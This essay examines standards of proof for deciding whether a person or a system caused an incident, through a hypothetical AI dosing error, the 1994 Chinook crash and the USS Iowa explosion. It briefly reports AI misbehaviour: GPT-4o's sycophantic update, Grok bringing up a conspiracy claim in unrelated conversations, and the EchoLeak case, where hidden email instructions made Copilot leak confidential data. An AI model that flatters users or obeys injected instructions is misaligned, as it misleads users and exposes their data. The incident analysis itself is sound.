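# Standards of proof for ruling out system fault in AI incidents

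## What investigators must prove, and what counts as a system fault

A standard of proof is how certain a decision maker must be before accepting a claim. Courts, coroners and accident investigators use different standards. The choice of standard matters for AI incidents because people increasingly do skilled work with AI systems, and when that work goes wrong, investigators often cannot tell from the surviving records whether the person or the system failed. They must then blame the person, blame the system or leave the cause undetermined.

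Suppose a hospital uses an AI system that reads each patient's record and displays a suggested dose. A pharmacist looks at the suggestion, approves it and types the figure into the order. An order goes through at 50 milligrams when the right dose was 5, and the patient suffers serious harm. The system keeps an activity log, a timed record of what it received, produced and did, but the log is missing the 90 seconds when the suggestion was on the screen. The screen may have shown 50, or it may have shown 5 and the pharmacist misread it. The pharmacist remembers seeing 50, but that doesn't settle which happened, because someone who had misread the figure would remember the same thing.

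### Burden, standard, evidence and presumption

If the evidence leaves the two accounts evenly matched, a safety investigator can write "undetermined", but a judge must decide the point one way or the other. In *In re B (Children)* (2008), a child-protection case in the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, Lord Hoffmann described legal fact-finding as a binary system whose only values are 0 and 1. When the tribunal remains in doubt, the burden of proof determines which party loses on that point. If the hospital has to prove that the pharmacist misread the screen, the hospital fails, and the court treats the misreading as if it never happened. If the pharmacist has to prove that the screen showed 50, the pharmacist fails on the same evidence. A patient who sued one party over the misreading and another over the display could lose both cases, even if everyone agreed that one of the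 two accounts must be true. Baroness Hale remarked in the same judgment that judges can usually make up their minds without relying on the burden, so it matters most in cases like the pharmacist's, where the best record is gone.

How sure the decision maker must be is a separate question, and lawyers usually answer it with a ladder of three rungs:

- **Balance of probabilities**, which American courts call the preponderance of the evidence. The claim has to be more likely true than not. This is the ordinary civil standard.
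- **Clear and convincing evidence**, an intermediate standard that American courts use in some civil cases with more than money at stake, such as deportation and allegations of fraud.
- **Beyond reasonable doubt**, the criminal standard.

A standard of proof divides the risk of error between the parties. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about a man's indefinite commitment to a mental hospital, the US Supreme Court reasoned that the parties to a private dispute over money should share that risk roughly equally. In a criminal trial, society bears almost all of the risk and accepts that some guilty people will go free. The court chose the middle standard for commitment, clear and convincing evidence, because a wrongly confined person loses far more than the state does from a wrong release.

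Courts dislike putting numbers on standards of proof, but researchers have tried. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's methods report *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008) cites American work that put the civil standard at or just above 50 per cent, clear and convincing evidence at about 66 per cent, and the criminal standard at 90 per cent or more. On those figures, a tribunal that thought a misreading 60 per cent likely would find against the pharmacist only under the civil standard. Real tribunals probably don't apply the standards this neatly. Other research cited in the report found that jurors could not reliably distinguish the three standards when they were described in words, although numbers helped.

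A decision maker can also reach a high probability on poor evidence. The standard of evidence therefore sets the quantity and quality of evidence that a decision maker needs before treating the standard of proof as met. The ATSB gives the example of an engine type in which a manufacturing problem causes 51 per cent of failures. That figure alone would not justify blaming the problem for the next failure; investigators would need evidence linking the problem to that particular engine. In the pharmacist's case, a statistic that most dosing errors are misreadings would have the same weakness, because it describes pharmacists in general.

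Missing recordings have prevented investigators from making findings. After the 2005 air crash at Lockhart River in Queensland, many experts might have thought it likely that poor coordination between the pilots had contributed. The investigators declined to make that finding because, without a cockpit voice recording, they did not have enough evidence to meet their own threshold of 66 per cent.

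Australian courts also demand better evidence for more serious findings. They follow *Briginshaw v Briginshaw*, a 1938 adultery case in which Justice Dixon warned against reaching serious conclusions through "inexact proofs, indefinite testimony, or indirect inferences". One clock might then be enough to establish the time of the pharmacist's order, but a finding that could end the pharmacist's career would need far stronger evidence. It is unclear how much stronger, and Justice McHugh, who later sat on the same court, thought the rule meant little more than "we had better look at this a bit more closely". English judges are even more sceptical. In *In re B* the Lords held that the seriousness of an allegation does not change the civil standard, and Baroness Hale saw no necessary connection between how serious an event is and how probable it is.

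Finally, a tribunal may start from a presumption, something it takes as true until someone gives evidence against it. As the legal commentator David Allen Green explains, a presumption also fixes which side has to produce that evidence. English courts presume that a computer was working properly. If the tribunal starts there, it will take the screen to have shown 5 unless the pharmacist can point to a malfunction, and the best place to look for one would have been the missing 90 seconds. Without the presumption, a hospital that relied on the system's records would have to show that the system was sound. (All this assumes that a system in working order would have suggested 5, which is a less safe assumption than it sounds.)

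### Fault, error and negligence

People often treat three claims as one in such cases: that no system fault occurred, that the pharmacist erred, and that the pharmacist was negligent. Each needs its own evidence. The first depends on what the software computed and what the screen displayed, and evidence about the pharmacist's training or tiredness can't settle that. A human error is an act or omission that contributed to the incident, whether or not anyone deserves blame for it, such as a pharmacist misreading a figure at the end of a double shift. To establish negligence, investigators must also judge what care was due by asking what a reasonable pharmacist would have done with that screen and workload.

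Carelessness may also have no effect on the outcome. Suppose the pharmacist skipped a compulsory second check that would have consisted of looking at the same wrong screen again. Skipping it broke a rule but did not change the outcome. The legal scholar Richard Wright, whom the ATSB quotes at length, divides a negligence claim into three questions: whether the defendant behaved wrongly, whether the wrongful part of the conduct contributed to the injury, and whether some policy excuses the defendant anyway. Only the second is a causal question. Wright concedes that courts often blur the three.

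An incident can involve both a system fault and human error. Lawyers usually test for a cause by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the event in question, and several events can pass that test at once. If the screen displayed the right dose as "5.0" with a decimal point so faint that the pharmacist read 50, the pharmacist misread a correct figure and the interface was also defective. If the screen did show 50 while the patient's chart, open in the next window, gave a maximum of 10, either a correct display or a glance at the chart would have kept the patient safe. An investigator who proves either human error or a system fault has therefore not ruled out the other.

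### The kinds of inquiry

The pharmacist might face several inquiries over the same afternoon, each with a different purpose.

| Inquiry | What it is for | Question in the pharmacist's case |
|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | Preventing a recurrence, without blame or liability | What made the overdose possible, and what would stop the next one? |
| Disciplinary or regulatory | Judging conduct against professional or regulatory standards | Did the pharmacist check the dose as the rules require? |
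| Coronial inquest | Establishing who died, when, how and from what cause | If the patient died, how did the overdose come about? |
| Civil claim | Deciding who is legally responsible for the loss | Did the pharmacist, the hospital or the software's maker cause the harm in a way that makes them liable? |
| Criminal trial | Deciding whether an accused person is guilty of an offence | Can the prosecution prove every element of an offence? |

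A disciplinary panel may not need to know what caused the harm. If the rules require a second check and the pharmacist skipped it, that is a breach regardless of what the screen showed. The danger is that others will then read the panel's finding as an explanation of the overdose.

Safety investigators try not to assign blame. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), which governs air accident investigations, identifying a cause does not imply fault or liability, and investigations must stay separate from proceedings that apportion either. England has applied the same idea to hospitals through the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). The government's Health Bill would abolish HSSIB and give its work to the Care Quality Commission, the health and care regulator. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59*, a record of the parliamentary debate, the health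 minister Karin Smyth told MPs that the investigations would still aim at learning rather than blame.

Safety findings can still affect liability, even when investigators don't assign blame. The ATSB quotes a study of American air accident investigations in which people on all sides described the official finding of probable cause as a "roadmap to liability". Coroners in Australia do not assign blame either, yet parties use inquests to test witnesses for a later civil claim. A safety report that named the pharmacist's misreading as a cause could do much the same damage as a finding of fault, even if its preface said it did not assign blame.

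### Harm without a bug

Looking only for a malfunction is too narrow a way to rule out a system fault in an AI incident, because harm can also come from the system's development or use. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, under which an AI incident is harm that results from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system.

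Training can cause harm even when the code has no defects. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model sycophantic. Harm can also come from instructions in the system prompt, the text that a developer supplies with every conversation. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

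The information and tools available at the time also matter. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that gives good advice when it can look up a customer's orders and generic advice when a limit on the number of requests blocks the lookup. Suppose the hospital system similarly could not retrieve the patient's kidney results and fell back on the standard adult dose of 50 milligrams, which was dangerous for this patient. Every component would have run as its designers intended. The suggestion would have broken a specification only if someone had written one for missing kidney results, and if the hospital asked its supplier for a list of known bugs, the supplier might truthfully say there were none. The suggestion would still be a system fault in the sense used here, which covers harmful behaviour as well as defects.

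Ordinary medical software already causes harm of this kind. Pulse Today's *GP IT supplier warned software feature could pose patient safety risk* describes an official warning to Optum, the largest supplier of IT systems to English general practices. The warning followed the death of an 88-year-old man whose repeat prescription a software feature had automatically removed from the active list. Hospitals can also create hazards after the supplier has finished. HSSIB found that local configuration of electronic patient records had introduced risks that the organisations had failed to recognise.

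### Why logs have gaps

Most reasons for missing records are mundane, even if the gaps look suspicious. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep complete logs by default, and they explain how current practice often leaves investigators without them.

- **Deletion on a schedule.** When they wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. An investigation that opens in the sixth week may find nothing.
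- **Agreements not to store data.** OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers "zero data retention". A hospital worried about patient confidentiality is just the sort of customer that might want it.
- **Redaction.** Logs contain personal information, so those who report an incident may remove parts before they share it.
- **Storage costs.** Full records of every component take up space, and somebody pays for it.
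- **Things that nobody recorded.** An agent's log may consist of browser snapshots and omit a setting that the user accepted in an earlier session. In the same way, a log of the dose that the model produced is not a record of the figure that the screen displayed. The pharmacist's log might have left the question open even with all its seconds intact.
- **Scattered custody.** The user knows which permissions and settings were active, while the developer may hold the model's reasoning traces and the history of changes to the system. Developers also have weak incentives to share some of what they find.

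Outsiders may be unable to determine why an incident occurred even when everyone agrees on what happened. In the EchoLeak vulnerability of 2025, an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Working from public information, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from a trusted user's requests or had identified them and followed them anyway. To find out, they would have needed the activity logs, the reasoning traces and the documentation of Copilot's defences.

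For the pharmacist, much depends on why the 90 seconds are missing from the log. A logging server that drops entries when busy would have lost them whether the screen showed 5 or 50, but a crash in the display software could have caused both the gap and the wrong figure.

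## The view that blaming a person requires near-certainty

Some investigators think nobody should blame a person for an accident unless the evidence almost rules out other explanations. In 1983 the Royal Air Force adopted an extreme version of this view for aircrew who had died. A board of inquiry could find them negligent only where there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". In 1994 a helicopter crash on the Mull of Kintyre, a headland in western Scotland, started a long dispute about what that standard required. The helicopter had no flight recorders, a newly fitted computer controlled its engines, and nobody on board survived. Investigators had to reconstruct events without a full record, much like anyone trying to reconstruct the 90 seconds missing from the pharmacist's log.

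### The crash of ZD576

On 2 June 1994, Chinook ZD576 left RAF Aldergrove in Northern Ireland for Fort George, near Inverness, carrying a crew of four and 25 members of the Northern Ireland security and intelligence community. Seventeen minutes later it hit a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre, 810 feet above sea level, killing everyone on board. The fullest account is *The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011), the report of an independent panel the government appointed to re-examine the evidence.

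ZD576 had flown only 57 hours since an upgrade and had reached Northern Ireland two days before the crash. The upgrade included a digital engine control system (FADEC), which regulates the fuel supply to the engines. The Ministry of Defence's own testers at Boscombe Down had been unable to verify the system's software. On other upgraded Chinooks, engines had surged or shut down without any command from the pilots, and false warning lights had come on.

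The ministry did not routinely fit voice or data recorders to military aircraft when the RAF bought its Chinooks. Before the crash it had decided to add them to the fleet, but the work was not finished until 2002. The wreckage was a poor substitute for recorder data. After the first impact the helicopter travelled almost 200 metres, struck the ground upside down and caught fire. The fire damaged about 80 per cent of the fuselage and destroyed the rest.

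The nearest thing to an activity log was the memory of the navigation computer, which was not designed as a recorder. Its manufacturer recovered a few figures from it. When the helicopter was 0.81 nautical miles from its first waypoint, near the Mull lighthouse, a member of the crew selected the next one, near Fort William. The display should then have shown the pilots that they needed to steer left. The helicopter kept heading for the Mull and hit the hillside about 20 seconds later. Simulations suggested that it had been flying at 150 knots and climbing gently until its nose came up sharply in the last four seconds.

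The crew had planned to fly low and navigate by sight. At their speed, RAF rules required them to see 5.5 kilometres ahead. If they lost sight of the surface, they had to climb rapidly to at least 2,400 feet while turning away from high ground. People on the Mull were standing in fog, and none of them saw the helicopter arrive.

A board of three officers under Wing Commander Andrew Pulford reported in February 1995. They considered three scenarios and judged it most probable that the crew had chosen a rate of climb too low to clear the high ground. They did not find either pilot negligent. Their first draft did not discuss human failings at all, because they thought the evidence was too thin. After senior officers showed dissatisfaction, the board added that the captain, Flight Lieutenant Jonathan Tapper, had probably made an error of judgment, but that it would be wrong to criticise him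 on the available evidence. RAF regulations defined an error of judgment as an honest mistake by someone doing their best, and classed the result as an accident. Pulford later regretted adding the comment about Tapper.

The report then went up the chain of command. Air Vice Marshal John Day concluded that Tapper and the co-pilot, Flight Lieutenant Richard Cook, had both been "negligent to a gross degree", and Air Chief Marshal William Wratten agreed. The two reviewing officers had the same evidence as the board and applied the same rule, but reached the opposite conclusion.

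Most of the later inquiries that took a view sided with the board.

| Inquiry | Standard of proof | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAF board, 1995 | Absolutely no doubt whatsoever | Named a most probable cause; no finding of negligence |
| Reviewing officers, 1995 | The same, as they understood it | Both pilots grossly negligent |
| Scottish fatal accident inquiry, 1996 | Balance of probabilities | Could not determine the cause |
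| Commons Defence Committee, 1998 | None; it declined to act as an appeal court | No view on the cause |
| Commons Public Accounts Committee, 2000 | Absolutely no doubt whatsoever | Negligence finding not justified |
| Lords Select Committee, 2002 | Absolutely no doubt whatsoever | Negligence finding not justified |
| Philip and colleagues, 2011 | Absolutely no doubt whatsoever | Negligence finding should be set aside |

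The Scottish result is the most awkward for the reviewing officers. Sheriff Stephen Young heard 18 days of evidence and needed only to find a cause more likely than not. He still could not conclude that the crew had chosen too shallow a climb, and he thought the board had made a speculative leap in saying so. Even the most probable of three scenarios can have a probability below 50 per cent. Nobody had asked the sheriff about negligence, but Lord Jauncey, who chaired the Lords committee, later pointed out in a parliamentary debate that a judge who cannot establish a cause cannot find negligence either.

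### Why the RAF adopted the rule

The rule came from a working party that the RAF set up in 1982 under Air Commodore D. J. Hine. The RAF's first Inspector of Flight Safety was worried that boards were finding negligence too readily on sparse evidence. Hine told Philip and colleagues that aircrew felt the same, especially about accidents with no obvious cause. One senior officer wrote to the working party that crews were ejecting too late from doomed aircraft because they expected to be found negligent and stayed to try to fix the problem.

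The dead were also at a severe procedural disadvantage. Living aircrew facing blame could have a lawyer, question witnesses and give evidence. If a board found them negligent, disciplinary proceedings would probably follow, and the evidence would be heard again from the beginning. Dead aircrew had no representation and no appeal, so the board's verdict on them was final. The officers who reviewed the verdict might also command the flying operations under investigation. Hine's working party wanted to take accident investigation out of the chain of command, but several RAF commands resisted. The "absolutely no doubt whatsoever" rule was one of the few changes the working party secured.

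The rule therefore compensated for an unfair procedure, which limits how far the reasoning extends to other cases. In 2008 the Mull of Kintyre Group, which represented some of the families, gave three reasons for treating the dead differently: they could not defend themselves, their deaths had probably removed important evidence, and blaming them had no disciplinary purpose. The pharmacist is alive, can hire a lawyer and may go on dispensing drugs, so only the loss of evidence fits that case well.

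Philip and colleagues read the rule literally, as an objective test. A reviewing officer had to ask whether any doubt existed, including in other people's minds, so feeling certain was not enough. The three members of the board had doubts, and because those doubts were not irrational, their superiors had no power to override them.

The pilots' families did not have to prove that anything had gone wrong with the helicopter, and missing evidence could not count against the pilots. A board could name the most likely cause from an incomplete record, but it could not assume that a cockpit recording would have confirmed it. Even a speculative doubt, based on a hypothesis without any supporting evidence, could be enough to prevent a finding of blame. The panel let a board disregard a doubt only if no sensible decision maker, aware of the responsibilities involved, would entertain it. It adapted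 this exception from a judgment by Lord Diplock.

### The doubts that the reviewing officers set aside

The most serious doubt was whether the helicopter had been working properly. A. N. Cable, an inspector from the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, had examined the wreckage in what he called the most prolonged and intensive investigation of his career there. He told the board that he had found no evidence of a malfunction that could have contributed to the crash, apart from a possible fault in the radar altimeter, but that the helicopter's serviceability before impact "could not be positively verified". He thought he would probably have found traces of a relevant malfunction if there had been one, but he could not be sure. The reviewing officers nevertheless assumed that the pilots had been in control of a serviceable aircraft.

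Cable had specific reasons for caution. A Chinook's flight controls had several points where a single fault, such as a jammed linkage, could make the helicopter uncontrollable. Many control components were mounted on pallets with bonded inserts, and an insert had already come loose on ZD576 after its upgrade. Cable found most of the inserts detached in the wreckage, but he could not tell whether the crash had torn them out or some had failed in flight. When Philip and colleagues put his conclusions to Day, Day replied that every report from the branch had such caveats. They concluded that Day had disregarded the only expert evidence on the wreckage and relied on his own judgment.

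The reviewing officers were also surer about the weather than the evidence allowed, since none of them, though experienced airmen, knew what the crew could see. Wratten believed that solid cloud covered the Mull from about 300 feet up. Pulford thought that the cloud was broken, and that over the sea the crew had probably been in "goldfish bowl" conditions, in which a pilot can see the water below but no horizon ahead. Day accepted that the crew might have entered cloud without realising it, but said they should then have climbed or turned at once.

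Nobody could explain why two capable special forces pilots, with no record of recklessness, would fly fast and low towards cloud-covered high ground. Day found it incomprehensible. Both reviewing officers declined to pursue the question, saying any answer would be speculation, and Wratten added that experienced pilots were often the ones tempted into risky manoeuvres. That may be true, but an investigator who refuses to ask why a crew behaved strangely will also miss any innocent explanation. The board and the station commander at RAF Odiham, the helicopter's home base, had suggested distraction, and the board had also considered disorientation. Day rejected these explanations as unlikely to have prevented such an experienced crew from flying safely, but the rule required him to rule them out completely.

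The history of the upgraded Chinook made some of these possibilities harder to dismiss. The flight manuals were incomplete and in places misleading, so crews could not respond to some emergencies by instinct. Tapper had felt unprepared to fly the new version and had asked for its delivery to be delayed, but his superiors refused. A false warning, or a delay while the pilots worked out how to respond to one, was therefore a realistic possibility, although none of this is evidence that a warning light came on during the last flight.

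Finally, without a voice recording, nobody could tell whether one of the pilots had seen the danger and objected, although Cook was almost certainly flying and Tapper navigating. The reviewing officers blamed both because both were responsible for the aircraft's safety. Philip and colleagues called this a presumption of negligence. Wratten told them that clearing both pilots because they might have disagreed would have looked like a "whitewash", although he and Day denied being influenced by public reaction.

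### The government's case

The government gave its fullest defence of the finding in July 2002, in reply to the Lords committee. Geoff Hoon, then defence secretary, accepted that the standard of proof was higher than the criminal one and that any other plausible explanation would defeat the finding, but he argued that there was none (Hansard, 2002).

He started with the waypoint change. Pilots struggling to control a helicopter would not have stopped to reprogram its navigation computer, and the Lords committee itself thought it highly unlikely that they would. The crew were therefore in control about 20 seconds before impact. The helicopter had averaged 158 knots since early in the flight and was still doing at least 147 when it hit the hillside, so it probably had not slowed much. The positions of the controls in the wreckage suggested that the pilots had demanded high power and a nose-up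 attitude in the last few seconds, and that the helicopter had responded.

A malfunction would therefore have had to start after the waypoint change, hold the helicopter on a course into the hill and clear in time for the pilots to pull up. Hoon argued that a control jam could do this only after a strange sequence of events, in which the helicopter first went nose down at full power and the controls then froze so completely that the crew could not turn, climb or slow down. He also rejected the theory about the loose inserts. Because the controls were hydraulically powered, a detached part would have changed how they felt to the pilots but not made the helicopter uncontrollable.

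The ministry had also asked Boeing, which made the Chinook, to review its earlier analysis and run a full simulation of the engine control system. One theory was that the crew had slowed to about 80 knots for the waypoint change and that a failure had then made the helicopter accelerate out of control. Boeing found that a helicopter flying below 80 knots at that point could not, with normal acceleration, have reached the speed the Chinook had before the final pull-up. Hoon added that all the available evidence indicated the engines had worked normally until impact, and that the Lords committee had accepted that the engine control system had no bearing on the crash.

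The reviewing officers also argued that the pilots were already negligent by the time they changed the waypoint, whatever happened in the last 20 seconds. If the pilots could see the Mull, they should have recognised the danger and turned away. If they could not, they had already lost the visibility that the rules required and should have been climbing. Negligence did not have to be the only cause, so a later malfunction would not have excused them.

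This is a strong case that the pilots made a mistake, but a weaker case for certainty, partly because some of the facts are less firm than Hoon made them sound. Cable had warned that the helicopter hit the ground more than once, so nobody could tell whether the settings found in the wreckage dated from the first impact or from the break-up afterwards. Bernard Jenkin, the Conservative defence spokesman, noticed that Hoon had listed as a fact that the helicopter was "almost certainly" responding to its controls, and replied that almost certainly is not the same as absolutely no doubt whatsoever.

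Lord Jauncey criticised the simulation in the Lords debate reported in Hansard. He said his committee had never relied on a speed of 80 knots. That figure came from a yachtsman who had never seen a Chinook before, and the true speed at the waypoint change was unknown. Boeing's original simulation had the helicopter climbing at 1,000 feet a minute at 150 knots, but a special forces pilot tried and failed to reproduce this, and Day's mathematical model reached only 650 feet a minute. Jauncey accepted that Boeing's later work changed the position slightly. Above all, a simulation could show which movements fitted the evidence but not whether the pilots had commanded them. Boeing's acceleration figure also assumed that the helicopter accelerated normally, although the question was whether something abnormal had happened.

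Jauncey also thought the waypoint change made sense if the crew could see the shoreline below the cloud and intended to turn left and follow the coast. They might still have had room to turn, because a helicopter can turn much more tightly when it slows down. If that was their plan, something stopped them. Two pilots who gave evidence to the committee, including the RAF test pilot Squadron Leader Robert Burke, thought a control jam was the most likely reason.

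So the argument about the waypoint change depends on how fast the helicopter was going and what the pilots could see, and neither is known. Hoon may well have been right that a jam was improbable, but he was comparing how likely different explanations were, and the rule required him to exclude all but one.

### Whether any evidence could meet the standard

Day objected, telling Philip and colleagues that if an inspector's caveats were enough to block a finding, "no deceased aircrew could ever be found negligent", because something is always missing from a wreck. An RAF lawyer had advised him in 1995 that people can hardly ever be certain of anything, so the standard had to mean something achievable. The lawyer had first seen the board's report three days before sending the advice, and could not find out where the rule had come from.

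The objection has some force. Cable himself said in his experience nobody could prove that an aircraft had not malfunctioned before a crash. If every possible undetectable malfunction counts as a doubt, boards might as well not consider negligence.

Hine, who had drafted the rule, thought it could be satisfied. He gave the Lords committee examples of cases in which a board could find gross negligence, and said the board would need "overwhelming positive evidence". Suppose ZD576 had carried a voice recorder and a flight data recorder. The voice recording has the pilots agreeing to stay low in thick cloud to save time, and the flight data shows the helicopter responding normally to every movement of the controls. Someone could still propose a malfunction that left no trace on either recorder, but presumably no sensible decision maker would entertain that kind of doubt, so the board could find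 negligence.

The panel let a hypothesis without evidence defeat a finding, and it rejected the ministry's distinction between honest doubt and implausible conjecture. Yet its own exception for doubts that no sensible person would entertain must also exclude some conjectures. The two tests differ mainly when there is no evidence either way. Under the ministry's test, a possible malfunction counts only if there is plausible evidence for it, whereas under the panel's it counts unless there is good evidence against it. The helicopter burned and had no recorders, so the outcome depends on which test is used.

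On this reading, the standard can be met, but only with very good records. The RAF could set it so high because it lost little when a board failed to meet it. Both reviewing officers agreed there was little point in finding dead aircrew negligent, and in 1997 ministers stopped boards from attributing blame or negligence in cases of death or serious injury. The ZD576 board had still recommended flight recorders for every Chinook and a proper procedure for climbing out of cloud. A hospital deciding whether a pharmacist is safe to keep dispensing would have more to lose from a standard it could rarely meet.

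The rule also covered only negligence, so a board could say that a dead pilot had probably made an error without claiming certainty. But Philip and colleagues agreed with Pulford that the evidence on ZD576 was too poor to support even that conclusion. Their objection to the "error of judgment" sentence was therefore mostly about the quality of the evidence, and it would have applied under a much lower standard of proof.

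### Cleared without a finding against the helicopter

The panel recommended that the ministry set aside the finding of gross negligence and consider apologising to the pilots' families. It did not find that the helicopter had malfunctioned, and it declined to choose between the competing technical theories. It allowed that it may well have been "very likely or probable" that the helicopter was serviceable. It thought the board was right to make no positive finding about the cause. The pilots were cleared because nobody could prove negligence, and in the terms used here the cause remains undetermined.

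Many of the families want a more definite answer. The Chinook Justice Campaign, which most of them have joined since 2024, wants a judge-led public inquiry and the release of files it says the ministry has sealed until 2094. It argues that the helicopter should never have been flying. Its petition, *Justice for the 29*, refers to "fatal software flaws". *Chinook ZD576*, a list of 335 questions, describes the aircraft as unairworthy and says the ministry had forbidden its most experienced test pilots to fly it.

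These are the campaign's claims, and no inquiry has found that a software fault caused the crash. Philip and colleagues did confirm that Boscombe Down could not verify the software and stopped flying the upgraded Chinook shortly before the accident, though they noted that such pauses were not unusual during testing. Even if the campaign is right about airworthiness and the helicopter should not have been in service, a pilot's mistake could still have caused the crash. Proof of the campaign's claims would make it harder to assume that the controls and engines were working, but investigators would still have to establish what happened in those 20 seconds.

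The government has resisted a new inquiry. According to MyFinanceReporter's *Chinook Justice Campaign Escalates Fight for Public Inquiry After 30 Years* (2025), it called the crash a tragic accident and said six earlier inquiries were enough. The families went to the High Court in July 2026 to seek permission for a judicial review. Morning Star's *MoD ‘cannot be allowed to win’ over Chinook crash inquiry, say families* reports that the government argued they had applied too late.

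The ministry has meanwhile been conducting its own review. Baker (2026) reported in *Chinook families urge Labour MPs at party conference to press PM* that the families wrote to every Labour MP in September, asking them to press the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, for an independent review. The families complained that the ministry was judging its own conduct and had asked them to identify documentary sources for some of the questions it was investigating. After Robert Burke's death on 26 October, the Chinook Justice Campaign's *Join The Campaign Today* still described the ministry's report as due before Parliament that autumn and asked Burnham for a meeting.

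### The USS Iowa explosion

The US Navy had withdrawn a similar finding three years before the Chinook crash, under a lower standard. On 19 April 1989 an explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa killed 47 sailors while a crew was loading one of the guns. The Navy's first investigation, led by Rear Admiral Richard Milligan, rejected the accidental causes it considered and concluded that one of the dead, Clayton Hartwig, had most probably caused the explosion on purpose. The investigators relied partly on chemical traces that they took to be from an improvised detonator, and partly on a psychological profile that FBI analysts had compiled after Hartwig's death.

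Congress then had Sandia National Laboratories, a government weapons laboratory, examine the technical evidence. Its scientists found that ordinary materials on the ship, such as lubricants and seawater, could explain the traces. They also found signs that the loading machinery had rammed the bags of propellant too far into the gun, and suggested that ramming them too fast could have ignited the powder. In May 1990 Navy testers dropped weights onto propellant to simulate fast ramming. On the eighteenth drop the powder exploded, and the Navy reopened its investigation.

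In October 1991 Admiral Frank Kelso, the Navy's most senior officer, withdrew the finding against Hartwig because there was no clear and convincing proof, and expressed regret to Hartwig's family. Kelso did not accept Sandia's explanation either, and the Navy left the cause undetermined. Sandia's theory would not necessarily have cleared everyone in the turret, since either a crewman's mistake or a machinery fault could have caused the fast ramming.

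The Navy reached this result by requiring clear and convincing evidence, the middle American standard of proof, which is far less strict than "absolutely no doubt whatsoever." But Hartwig's defenders had a physical test in which another explanation worked, and the Chinook pilots' families did not. For ZD576 there was only a malfunction that Cable could not exclude, so how much a middle standard would have protected the pilots depends on how likely one thinks that malfunction was. Sheriff Young could not find a cause even on the balance of probabilities, which suggests that a middle standard might have been enough.

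## The view that investigators should state the most probable cause

Safety investigators usually accept less than certainty because they are trying to prevent the next accident. While they wait for proof, other crews keep flying the same aircraft and other pharmacists keep using the same screen. Many investigators therefore think they should say what probably happened, state how confident they are, and leave blame to others. The ATSB made this case in unusual detail in its 2008 methods report, which gives a numerical threshold for "probably" and a procedure for deciding when a finding meets it.

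The most probable cause may still be less likely than not, as with the Chinook board's three scenarios. The ATSB left "the most likely explanation" out of its recommended vocabulary because the phrase ranks explanations without indicating how likely any of them is. The ATSB required a finding to be probable in its own right.

### What a very high standard leaves out

The ATSB's predecessor had tried a standard close to near-certainty. In 1983 a tribunal criticised it for naming a pilot's action as the only cause of an accident, and its reports then began to list "significant factors", without which the accident would not have happened. Most investigators applied this definition strictly and listed a factor only if they were certain, or nearly certain, of its role. They could rarely be that sure about anything except mechanical failures and the actions of pilots, which happen close to the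 accident, so they seldom listed problems with how an organisation trained or supervised its staff.

A high standard can therefore work against the people it is supposed to protect. If investigators must be nearly certain before they name a cause, the pharmacist's approval of the order will easily meet the standard, because the order records it, but the hospital's decision to run the system without an alarm for excessive doses probably won't. The RAF avoided this problem because its rule applied only to findings of negligence.

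An Australian air force inquiry faced a similar choice in 2001, when it considered whether chemicals used on the fuel tanks of F-111 aircraft had made maintenance workers ill. According to the ATSB, the board of inquiry thought that the standards of proof used in science and the criminal courts were strongly biased towards finding a link unproven. That bias suited science and the criminal courts, but a finding of "unproven" would have weakened the board's safety recommendations, so it chose the balance of probabilities.

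The ATSB set a somewhat higher threshold. It first defined "probably" as 75 per cent or more, then in early 2007 changed this to more than 66 per cent, which is how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "likely". It thought the change made little practical difference. The threshold was a compromise, because requiring near-certainty would have produced few findings, while accepting anything over 50 per cent would have produced many that readers considered weak.

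At the inquest into the Lockhart River crash, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), whose oversight the investigators had criticised, argued that 66 per cent was too low to identify causes reliably. The coroner objected instead that nobody could measure the "vagaries of human behaviour" so precisely. The ATSB replied that it had given the figure only to indicate what "probable" meant, and that any standard, including the coroner's own, requires some estimate of likelihood.

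That seems right, and leaving the number out can make the standard unpredictable. The American study that described probable cause as a roadmap to liability also found that the meaning of "probable" changed from case to case. People demanded more certainty when an accident received more public attention, and at times they treated the phrase as meaning proof beyond reasonable doubt. A person under investigation could not have known in advance which meaning would apply.

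### Testing a factor

The ATSB used the term "safety factor" for any event or condition that increases risk. Its investigators put each suspected factor through up to three tests:

- **Existence.** Did it happen, or was it there?
- **Influence.** Without it, would the accident, its severity or another contributing factor probably have been avoided?
- **Importance.** If investigators cannot show that it had an influence, is it still worth pursuing because of the risk it poses in future?

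A factor that passes the first two is a contributing safety factor. The bureau has since shortened the term to "contributing factor" but kept "probably" in the definition. The requirement that a factor increase risk excludes some trivial causes. In one of the ATSB's examples, a train leaves ten minutes late because the driver was late for work, and it then hits a bus at a level crossing. If the train had left on time, it would have missed the bus, but the delay did not make the railway more dangerous.

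The importance test lets investigators act on a hazard without proving that it did any harm. After a Boeing 747 ran off the end of a runway at Bangkok in 1999, the investigators concluded that the airline's training for landing on wet runways had contributed to the accident. They did not think the runway's lack of grooves had contributed, but they still reported it as a safety issue.

Investigators fill in an evidence table for each main finding. They list every relevant item, comment on its strengths and weaknesses, and mark whether it supports the finding, opposes it, has no effect or leaves them unsure. They must also look for evidence they would expect to see but have not found, and for other explanations that would fit. They treat the finding as unproven until the evidence is good enough.

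A table for the claim that the pharmacist misread a correct screen might look like this:

| Evidence | Comment | Effect on the finding |
|---|---|---|
| The order was for 50 milligrams | A misreading and a wrong display would both produce this | None |
| The pharmacist remembers seeing 50 | So would someone who had misread a 5 | None |
| The pharmacist was finishing a double shift | Makes misreadings more common, but says little about this one | Weak support |
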